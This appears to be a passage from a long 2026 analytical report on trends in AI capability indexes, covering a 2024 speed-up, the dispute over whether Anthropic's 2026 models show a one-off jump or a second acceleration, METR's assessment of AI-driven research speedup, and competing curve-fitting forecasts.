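A hinge in September fits worse than one in April. If the line is also allowed to jump, September fits slightly better than April with the same number of parameters, not counting the choice of date. The difference between 133 and 138 is far too small to prove that there was a jump, but it means that the April date doesn't rule one out. The later models don't settle it either. The version with a jump gives 164.3 for Astra's release date and the April hinge gives 166.6, and the actual score is between the two.

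One of the 17 records probably also has the wrong date. The older edition's single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 132.3 in May 2024, seems to combine the September version's score with the May version's date. Epoch's newer edition puts the May version at only 127.2. The mismatch makes the frontier look faster in spring 2024 than it was. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces that entry, the best hinge moves only five weeks later, to 13 May. The evidence for a jump gets somewhat stronger, with an RSS of 128 for the separate lines against 141 for the hinge.

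### What could have caused it

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts April as the actual start of the speed-up. It attributes the speed-up to a broader shift, with more investment in reinforcement learning, richer post-training and more mature infrastructure, and treats reasoning models as only the most visible product of that shift. For the reasons just given, the April date isn't enough to support this explanation. The quick gains of non-reasoning models during 2024 are better evidence for it.

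An invention that developers adopt once should raise the frontier once, which would appear in the data as a step. The slope stays steeper only if something keeps growing faster than it did before.

Reasoning training is the obvious candidate to explain the jump. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led the model to good answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more compute an older model would have needed in ordinary training to match a reasoning model, using a curve of benchmark score against training compute fitted to a family of models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1. Estimates for other tests and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet centre on about ten times, with a range from 1 to 100. Reasoning training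 probably increased training compute by less than 20%.

A tenfold gain is large enough to explain the jump of 4 or 5 ECI points. Ho and colleagues estimated how capability rises with training compute in three families of Llama models, and found that ten times the compute adds about 9 points on average (7 to 11 across the families). This is a rough conversion between two uncertain estimates.

The timing also fits a jump in September 2024. Ho and colleagues extended the frontier trend from the start of that month and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when every record came from a reasoning model. They attribute the underestimate to the arrival of reasoning models. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by splitting METR's time horizons into a base-model component and a reasoning component, each with an S-shaped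 curve. The base component passes its point of fastest growth in November 2024, shortly after o1-preview, and most of the later improvement comes from reasoning. This is also consistent with base models speeding up through most of 2024, as the non-reasoning scores suggest.

But a developer can introduce reasoning only once, and the slope has stayed high for two years. The most likely reason is that developers then scaled up reinforcement learning from a very small base. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the faster growth largely to this scaling and argues that the effect should fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a large share of computing budgets and developers can no longer multiply it cheaply. Even if the boost is temporary, two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 would leave the time horizon about ten times higher than it would otherwise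 have been.

The dates are hard to check because developers rarely disclose how much reinforcement learning they use. They may well have increased it before September 2024, in models that didn't write out long chains of reasoning. That would account for some of the progress among non-reasoning models, and for a change of slope in the spring. But the explanation would fit almost any date, which makes it less informative. The predicted slowdown is easier to test, and the ECI showed no sign of it up to September 2026.

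Inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering, rose at the same time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens (word fragments) as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended thinking mode raised its output by a further 10 to 20 times. Epoch attributes the gain between these two models about equally to reasoning training and longer thinking. The rise in inference compute came with reasoning models, so its timing supports a jump in September rather than a bend in April. It could keep the slope steep only if models used more and more compute on each task, which users would have to pay for each time.

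These causes are difficult to separate because each depends on the others. Long thinking helps only if a model has been trained to use it, and developers do that training with reinforcement learning. Epoch acknowledges this difficulty with its own split, which could equally well mark when any of the three took off. Non-reasoning models released after September 2024 aren't a clean comparison group either, since developers can train them on the output of reasoning models, as DeepSeek partly did with DeepSeek-V3.

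The differences between subjects support the training explanations. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, which are the easiest to use for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch found essentially no benefit from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks it could compare, and very little on tests of creative writing or of guessing where a photograph was taken. The slope of 14 or 15 points a year may therefore exaggerate how much faster AI has improved at work that is harder to check.

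AI systems probably did not cause the 2024 acceleration by speeding up their own development. Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, points out that the acceleration came at least 18 months before coding models were good enough to help researchers much, which he dates to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex in autumn 2025. He also suspects the acceleration is temporary, because developers are scaling expensive methods from very low starting points. Claims about AI-driven research concern a further acceleration. METR's assessment of Anthropic, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was already on the faster slope.

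## The dispute over 2026: a one-off jump or a second acceleration

In September 2026 the newest record in the public index was still close to the steeper line that began in 2024. The argument about a further break started with Anthropic's private figures. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model scored well above the trend of earlier Claude models on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index. Analysts disagreed about whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a second acceleration.

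The answer also matters for Anthropic's safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable, has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. To cross it, AI must double the pace of progress and keep it doubled. A single model that arrives a few months early doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a faster pace that comes from better human ideas.

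### How Anthropic calculates the slope ratio

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced the AECI, which tracks model capabilities by applying Epoch's ECI method to a dataset that includes Anthropic's own test results. The dataset has about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the public data to the internal data, which is one reason the AECI isn't comparable with the public ECI.

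Anthropic then builds a frontier series from Claude models alone. A model can run with different amounts of thinking, so Anthropic uses each model's best-scoring configuration. It fits separate lines before and after a breakpoint and calculates the ratio of their slopes. It does this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before the newest release.

The slope ratio for Mythos Preview ranges from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the break is placed. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, which gives the low ratio. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, though the second slope covers only two months.

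Epoch kept its breakpoint away from the ends of the series. Anthropic puts the break near the end to get an early warning, but one or two models then determine the slope after the break.

Anthropic checked the ratio by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and it stayed fairly stable. Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. It was most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy to measure the model precisely, so the error bars on its score are wide.

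### What one model does to the ratio

Suppose the earlier line rises by b points a year and the newest model is J points above it. If the model comes out Δt years after the break, the line has risen by b·Δt since then and the model is at b·Δt + J. The later slope is therefore b + J/Δt, and the ratio is

slope ratio = 1 + J / (b·Δt)

Anthropic published the relevant numbers in its card for Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after the Mythos Preview card. A line fitted to the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it.

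| Break at | Time to Mythos Preview | Rise of the old line | Ratio from the formula | Anthropic's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 134 days | 5.0 points | 2.2 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 days | 2.3 points | 3.6 | 4.28 |

The formula doesn't reproduce Anthropic's ratios exactly, because it uses only the end point, while Anthropic fits a line to all the models in each segment, and because the earlier slopes in Anthropic's two cards differ slightly. But it explains most of the spread in the ratios. Both rows use the same model and the same size of jump, and moving the break by ten weeks raises the ratio from 2.2 to 3.6.

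A short window also magnifies the effect of score errors on the ratio. If Mythos Preview's true ability were 3 points lower than estimated (a hypothetical error), the ratio would fall by 0.6 with the break at Opus 4.5 and by 1.3 with the break at Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the old line, which Anthropic considers within the margin of error. If Opus 4.7 had been the newest frontier model, the formula would have given a ratio of 1.4 with the break at Opus 4.6, wrongly suggesting a considerable acceleration.

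The jump can instead be measured in time, as J/b. AI Impacts, a research group that has studied sudden advances in the history of technology, measures a discontinuity by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same progress. For Mythos Preview, this is 5.8/13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months. The result doesn't depend on where the break is or on the index's arbitrary units, which cancel out. It is modest compared with the jumps AI Impacts was mainly looking for, which were worth ten years or more of earlier progress.

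### Reasons to see a one-off jump

One model is weak evidence about a trend. If nine models are spaced evenly over two years and the last is 5.8 points above a line that rises by 13.6 points a year, refitting the line to all nine raises the slope by only 11%, to about 15.1. Todd made the same point about Mythos Preview, without the arithmetic, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and acknowledged that the result might be a fluke.

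He also suggested that Anthropic had trained an unusually large model. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it is about five times larger. In the Llama models that Ho and colleagues studied, ten times as much training compute added about 9 ECI points, so five times as much would add about 6, almost exactly the size of the jump. This match is weak evidence, because price is a poor guide to training compute and AECI points aren't ECI points. But if size explains the jump, Anthropic brought forward progress that it would have made later, and it can't make its models five times larger every few months.

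Opus 4.7 supports this reading, because it belongs to the older and presumably smaller tier of models and falls almost on the old trend line. But it is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's staff got access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, only seven weeks before the release of Opus 4.7, so it had little time to influence that model.

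Marcus and Naam disputed the size of the jump. Marcus cited a graph by Naam that converted Anthropic's internal scores to the public scale, where Mythos Preview looked much less exceptional. If the conversion is right, part of the jump came from Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. The conversion is rough, though, and at least one older score on the graph, for Claude 3 Opus, doesn't seem to match Epoch's. Even a perfect conversion would show only that the industry's best score hadn't jumped, and Anthropic's models could still have improved faster than before.

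Naam later turns to real work, and finds that in OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the popular forecasts predicted. This is a good reason to doubt that a faster rise in benchmark scores means an equally fast rise in usefulness. The OpenAI data is indirect evidence about Anthropic, which Naam says hasn't released comparable data.

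### The ratio after April

After a one-off jump, the slope ratio falls back towards 1, because the size of the jump, J, stays the same while the growth from the existing trend, b·Δt, keeps increasing. If the slope has doubled and the acceleration lasts, the ratio stays near 2.

The published estimates of the speedup did not fall, although a single jump would imply that they should. Mowshowitz reports that the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more. Infobae reports that Anthropic gave 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. METR then estimated 1.9 in its assessment of 5 November. The middle column below applies the formula to a single jump of 5.8 points, with the break on 1 October 2025.

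| Date of estimate | Ratio after a single jump | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | 1.8 | 1.86 to 4.3 |
| 22 September 2026 | 1.4 | at least 1.5 |
| End of October 2026 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

These estimates may not all use the same breakpoint or method, so the comparison is rough. The formula also understates how much a jump can steepen a fitted line. If the models are evenly spaced over a year and the jump comes halfway through, OLS gives a later slope of b + 1.5·J per year, and the ratio is 1.6. METR's 95% interval goes down to 1.5, so it doesn't quite exclude a single jump.

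The central estimate of 1.9 is harder to explain as a one-off jump. By the formula, a ratio of 1.9 after one year requires a jump of about 12 points, twice the size of Mythos Preview's. Anthropic may have had two or three smaller jumps instead, but a series that jumps with every new model is hard to distinguish from one with a steeper slope, and the difference hardly matters for most forecasts.

The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express lists three: Model 2, whose training ended in July; Model 3, in August or September; and Model 4, in September or October. Mowshowitz concedes that with public models alone one could reasonably see a step at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Much of the case for a second acceleration therefore depends on systems that outsiders can't test,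 and adding them also changes what the frontier series represents.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their time added up to about two and a half full-time people, and they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

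METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is a judgement by the METR staff who did the work, some of whom disagreed. The statistical estimate from AECI scores is 1.9, with a narrower interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval leaves out many possible errors, such as the index measuring the wrong things.

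The choice of analysis matters more than the interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

The figure could be too high or too low, according to METR's summary (German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). Apart from the possibly slow baseline, the true acceleration could be smaller if the AECI's focus on tasks with checkable answers exaggerates progress. It could be larger because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects.

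The figure also depends on the baseline. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes another comparison from METR, in which Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. This baseline starts five months earlier than the one in the main conclusion, and the result is still about 2. That is only mildly reassuring, because the two baselines share most of their months.

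### Anthropic and the rest of the industry

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests the gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Anthropic catching up with its competitors could produce a similar gap. Todd points out that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI before Mythos Preview, and Naam makes the same argument. The dates of METR's baseline give a specific reason for this concern. Claude 3 Opus took the ECI record in March 2024, just before the baseline begins, and OpenAI held the record by the time it ends. Anthropic took it back with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

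A simple calculation gives an idea of the effect. Let the industry's frontier rise by g points a year throughout. A developer starts level with it, falls k points behind over T₁ years, and catches up over the next T₂ years. Its slope ratio is

(g + k/T₂) / (g − k/T₁)

If the industry gains 14 points a year, a developer that falls a hypothetical 4 points behind over the 1.6-year baseline and catches up in the following year goes from 11.5 to 18 points a year. That is a ratio of about 1.6, with no speedup in the industry. For the ratio to reach 1.9, the developer would have to fall nearly 6 points behind, or about five months. Catching up could therefore account for much of METR's estimate for Anthropic, but only if the gap was fairly large. It can't account for the 1.4, if that figure really describes the whole industry.

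Up to September 2026, the released models on the public index show no second acceleration of the industry as a whole. GPT-5 scored 150, and growth of 14 points a year from there gives 165 at GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September 2026. If the pace had doubled at the start of October 2025, the frontier should have reached about 178 by Astra's release, or about 170 if the pace had risen by a factor of 1.4. Astra scored 166. However, the index leaves out unreleased models, and saturated benchmarks might compress scores at the top.

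Both results can be true. Anthropic may have sped up while behind its competitors, with its most advanced models still unreleased. In that case, the public frontier should start to rise faster when those models, or equally strong ones from other companies, come out. If they come out and the frontier keeps its old trend, the better explanation is that Anthropic was catching up or made a one-off jump.

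### Whether AI caused it

A slope ratio of 2 could have several causes. Anthropic could make faster progress because it hired more people, bought more computers or had a good idea, and each would bend the trend line in the same way.

In April Anthropic accepted that its trend had steepened but denied that AI had doubled the company's pace. It had interviewed the researchers behind the gains it could identify, and they had made the advances without much help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic considered this its most direct evidence but the hardest to show in public, because the details were sensitive. Several major research contributions that Mythos Preview was initially said to have made on its own turned out, on inspection, to be smaller than claimed or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

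A model's score reflects the research that went into building it, so any help from AI came from earlier models. Mythos Preview's high score could at most show that Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had sped up Anthropic's work. Any effect of Mythos Preview itself would appear only in later models.

The most disputed step is the inference from researchers' productivity to the pace of progress. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as without AI (the geometric mean of widely scattered answers). Progress also requires computing power to test ideas at scale, so it speeds up by much less than a factor of four. Anthropic estimated that overall progress sped up by less than a factor of two, and that doubling its pace would take roughly ten times the productivity uplift it saw, or about 40-fold.

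One can model this by assuming that the rate of progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to a constant power ε. If a 40-fold uplift in output doubles the rate, then ε is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated that a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75, which implies an ε of about 0.4. At that value, an uplift of less than sixfold would double the rate.

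By October the disagreement mattered more. The Indian Express reports that staff with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A 12-fold uplift speeds up progress by a factor of 1.6 with the lower value of ε and 2.7 with the higher one. The threshold lies between these two estimates, so whether it has been met depends on which value of ε is used.

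The survey answers are poor data. Infobae reports that they came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, and that METR considered them very weak evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a similar survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI, especially when AI has changed their work. The answers also use a different baseline from the slope ratio. Staff compared working with AI to working without it, whereas Anthropic already used AI between March 2024 and October 2025.

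Counts of code don't depend on self-assessment, but AI may well write longer code for the same job. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who led METR's original time-horizon paper, put this figure into several standard economic models. If a line of code is worth as much as before, all of the models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Even if he is right, doubling output would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3 with the two values of ε above.

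METR's reviewers saw more than these public figures, and they concluded that AI was the main cause by October. They were confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster, which removes the most obvious alternative. This also weakens the idea that bigger models explain the whole year, although one unusually large model in April could still explain the first jump. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and stressed how uncertain this was. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, which is consistent with what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview in April.

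The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, so the old rate has to be subtracted before the figure can be compared with the threshold. If the pace has doubled, the increase equals 100% of the old rate, and AI accounts for 80 of those percentage points. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate, which is well within METR's range but above its central estimate.

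People who have seen much the same evidence disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it already has, based on her reading of the report and the policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed the early-warning threshold, and agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

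Anthropic had been less certain in private than in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. With error bars this large, the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical meaning, although it determines whether a company has crossed a written threshold.

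Outsiders can't settle the matter because much of the evidence isn't public. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence is mainly the AECI estimate, which is stronger evidence that Anthropic sped up than of why it did. Bot Mutiny adds that METR disclosed a possible conflict of interest. A member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

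Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on the day the report came out. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speedup would help other companies go faster too. In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and of where it stands against its policy. That report would be most useful for the statistical question if it listed AECI scores and dates, including those of unreleased models, so that others could fit the lines themselves.

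## The case for smooth curves without breaks

Fitting a bend or a jump to the data requires choosing a date for it, and much of the argument about 2024 and 2026 is over that date. Two other interpretations don't require one. In the first, progress has been accelerating gradually all along. In the second, progress comes from a succession of technologies, each of which improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Both can fit the past scores closely, but they lead to opposite forecasts.

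### Gradual acceleration

A curve that steepens gradually will seem to have a break if you fit two straight lines to it. Suppose the top ECI score follows a parabola whose slope rises evenly from 5 to 17 points a year. Its average slope is 8 points a year in the first half of the period and 14 in the second. The ratio of these slopes is 1.75, close to the 1.85 of Epoch's hinge, even though the parabola has no break.

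Acceleration on the ECI, or on the logarithm of the time horizon, means that task length doubles in less and less time. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves. The table lists them from slowest to fastest implied growth, with t in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + b·t | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning models and all others | differs between the two groups |
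| Piecewise line | one line, or a line with one breakpoint if BIC favours it | changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | rises, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

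The exponential describes progress whose rate is proportional to the level already reached (measured from a), and the hyperbola describes progress whose rate is proportional to the square of that level. Either could arise if better AI systems speed up AI research. An exponential on METR's logged scale is a double exponential in the original units, so the number of doublings per year grows exponentially. The hyperbola becomes infinite at t₀, which no real quantity can do, so it must stop describing the data before then.

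### Testing the curves on later models

Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted results for models left out of the fit. This guards against overfitting, because a curve that fits noise in past results will usually predict later ones poorly.

Epoch used the ECI, METR's time horizon and two indexes of its own. The mathematics index combines question-by-question results from several tests, including FrontierMath, on the same scale as the ECI. The other index uses WeirdML V2, where models can score above zero by guessing and can't reach 100% on some questions. Epoch therefore rescaled each result to (score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate). For example, if guessing gave 25% and the maximum were 95%, a score of 60% would become 50%.

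Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. One version uses the frontier series, and another uses the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two have a value for every day, so years with many releases don't count for more than years with few. One of these carries the best score forward until the next record, and the other draws a straight line between records.

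Epoch tested the curves with expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, predicted the scores of models released in the following months and recorded the errors. It then added the next observation and repeated this until the data ran out. Epoch calculated the root mean square error for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month error as its main measure in advance, so it couldn't pick whichever horizon gave the most striking result.

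Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best on every measure except WeirdML V2. Several accelerating curves came close on the other three, so Epoch doesn't give a precise growth rate. These broad conclusions held for all four versions of the data.

To test how robust the ranking was, Epoch repeated the comparison, leaving out one observation at a time or, in the daily versions, one block containing 10% of the days. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best-performing curves. With fewer than 20 observations, each trial is more than 5% of the total, so leaving out a single influential model can be enough to add a curve to the set. Epoch calls the method approximate and says it isn't a formal statistical test.

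The forecasts also overlap, so one surprisingly good model adds to the error of every window that ends in the six months before its release. Only three full six-month periods fit between June 2024 and April 2026 without overlapping, which is very little evidence for ranking eight curves.

The winning pair of lines also benefited from hindsight. In June 2024 nobody outside the companies would have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none had been released. Cross-validation tests a curve's fitted parameters on unseen data, but Epoch chose which curves to compare after reasoning models had come out. The comparison is good evidence that progress sped up on three measures, but weaker evidence that a break describes the speed-up better than a smooth curve does.

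Continuing acceleration would make the rate of progress rise within the reasoning period. The top ECI score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. A parabola that started at 5 points a year in March 2023 and gained the same total by June 2026 would have risen about 3 points a year faster in the second interval than in the first. The nearly equal rates favour a break followed by a steady slope, but only slightly, because scores scatter around the trend by about 1.2 points, which is enough to shift the difference between two such short-term rates by about 3 points a year.

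### Progress as a series of S-curves

Epoch's smooth curves could only be straight or bend upwards, so its comparison could not test whether progress might level off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates that possibility with the airspeed record. The record rose through three or four generations of engines, from propellers to ramjets, and each generation improved until it neared its limits. The record has stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody found it worthwhile to develop a successor.

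A sum of logistic curves describes this kind of history:

y = Σ Kᵢ / (1 + e^(−kᵢ(t − mᵢ)))

Technology i eventually contributes Kᵢ, and kᵢ sets how quickly it does so. It improves fastest at the inflection point mᵢ, when it has made half its contribution. If new technologies arrive regularly, the total can look like a steady trend. If one arrives late, the total flattens and then rises again, much as the frontier did between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. But each technology adds three parameters, so a model with only a few technologies can fit almost any short series.

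Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani applied the idea to METR's data in February 2026, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They multiplied two components because reasoning needs a strong base model to work on:

h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Here h is the time horizon, b(t) is the quality of base models, and r(t) is the quality of reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning. Both b and r are logistic curves in the main version. The data cover 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

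They also proved that when several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together, growth is exponential before the first inflection point, slows as the curves level off one after another, and stops after the last. On a log scale, such a product can only bend downwards, so an acceleration like that of 2024 has to come from the "1 +" in the equation, which lets reasoning contribute nothing at first and a great deal later.

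Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error on the data used to fit them. The square root of this gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
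| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

These errors can't show which shape is right, because the curves were fitted in different ways. The single S-curve was fitted to minimize this error, METR's exponential to minimize errors in the logarithm, and the other three to predict success on individual tasks. The last row shows how much the fitting method matters. With γ₂ at zero, its equation becomes a simple exponential like METR's, so it should fit at least as well, yet its typical error is three times as large. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that their own curves have more parameters.

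### Checking the predicted plateau

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for the single S-curve is 6 June 2025. On its original tasks, METR gives horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve must therefore have been at about 100 minutes in early June, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the newest model in the dataset and had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. Its interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes includes the ceiling, so its result alone doesn't refute the curve. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 refutes it, because the low end of that model's interval is 5 hours, well above 200 minutes. Astral Codex Ten also notes that the first model released after the analysis departed from the forecast.

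The two-component version lasted longer. Its reasoning component reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2026 and can at most double after that. The base component has already passed its inflection point and will also less than double. The forecast horizon can therefore never exceed four times its June 2026 level, and its limit is probably closer to twice that level. Ge and colleagues say their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. METR's long-run trend, started from GPT-2, gives about 7.5 hours on that date, so the plateau should be below 30 hours and is probably nearer 15.

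Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a working week, which is above that range. Because there are doubts about that figure, it is weaker evidence against this version than Opus 4.6 is against the single curve. But Faisal also reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is rapid growth, not a plateau.

Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They considered continued exponential growth plausible. The conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has a more confident title but makes the same reservation, and calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating forecasts. They proposed testing forecasts against later data, and so far their curves have been less accurate than the exponential.

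A plateau that doesn't arrive by the predicted date may still come later. Astral Codex Ten accepts that growth must end eventually and suggests that people who have no model of the causes give a trend that has lasted T years a t/(T + t) chance of changing within the next t years. If the trend began in 2019 and has lasted seven years, the chance that it changes within two years is 2/9, or 22%. But this estimate depends on when the present trend began, which is in dispute. If it began in April 2024, it was about two years old when the article appeared in May 2026, and the chance was about 50%.

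### How curves that agree on the past diverge

A simple example shows why past data are such a poor guide to the shape of the curve. Suppose the time horizon was 5 minutes two years ago and is 320 minutes today, which is METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. With t in years since the start and the horizon in minutes, these four curves all pass through both points:

- steady exponential: 5 · 2^(3t)
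- quadratic on the log scale: 5 · 2^(2.4t + 0.3t²)
- hyperbolic on the log scale: 5 · 2^(297/(11 − t) − 27)
- S-curve: 765 / (1 + 152·e^(−2.35t))

| Curve | Two years ago | One year ago | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 5 min | 40 min | 5.3 h | 43 h | 341 h |
| Quadratic | 5 min | 32 min | 5.3 h | 80 h | 1,800 h |
| Hyperbolic | 5 min | 32 min | 5.3 h | 93 h | 3,700 h |
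| S-curve | 5 min | 49 min | 5.3 h | 11 h | 13 h |

Over the two years of data, every curve stays within about 25% of the steady exponential. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so differences of this size are too small to detect. But two years from now, the highest forecast is almost 300 times the lowest.

The example also shows why the accelerating curves were so close in Epoch's comparison. Six months ahead, the quadratic gives 19.6 hours and the hyperbola 20.5. A forecasting test at that distance can detect an early plateau, since the S-curve gives only 9 hours, but it can barely distinguish between kinds of acceleration.

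An S-curve's ceiling is especially hard to estimate before growth has slowed. If the middle value in the example falls from 49 minutes to 42, the ceiling rises from 13 hours to 45. At 40 minutes, the curve is a pure exponential with no ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cites this instability and the lack of any sign of slowing as reasons not to fit logistic curves.

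*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's task results, found the same problem in the real data. It estimates each model's ability together with each task's difficulty, which can differ between tasks that take people equally long. It fits ability over time with a linear, quadratic, power-law or saturating curve. The four curves fit about equally well, with scores for predicting left-out results that differ by at most about 6 points, but their forecasts for when models will have a 50% chance of completing very long tasks are far apart.

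| Shape | One-month tasks | 95% interval | 125-year tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |

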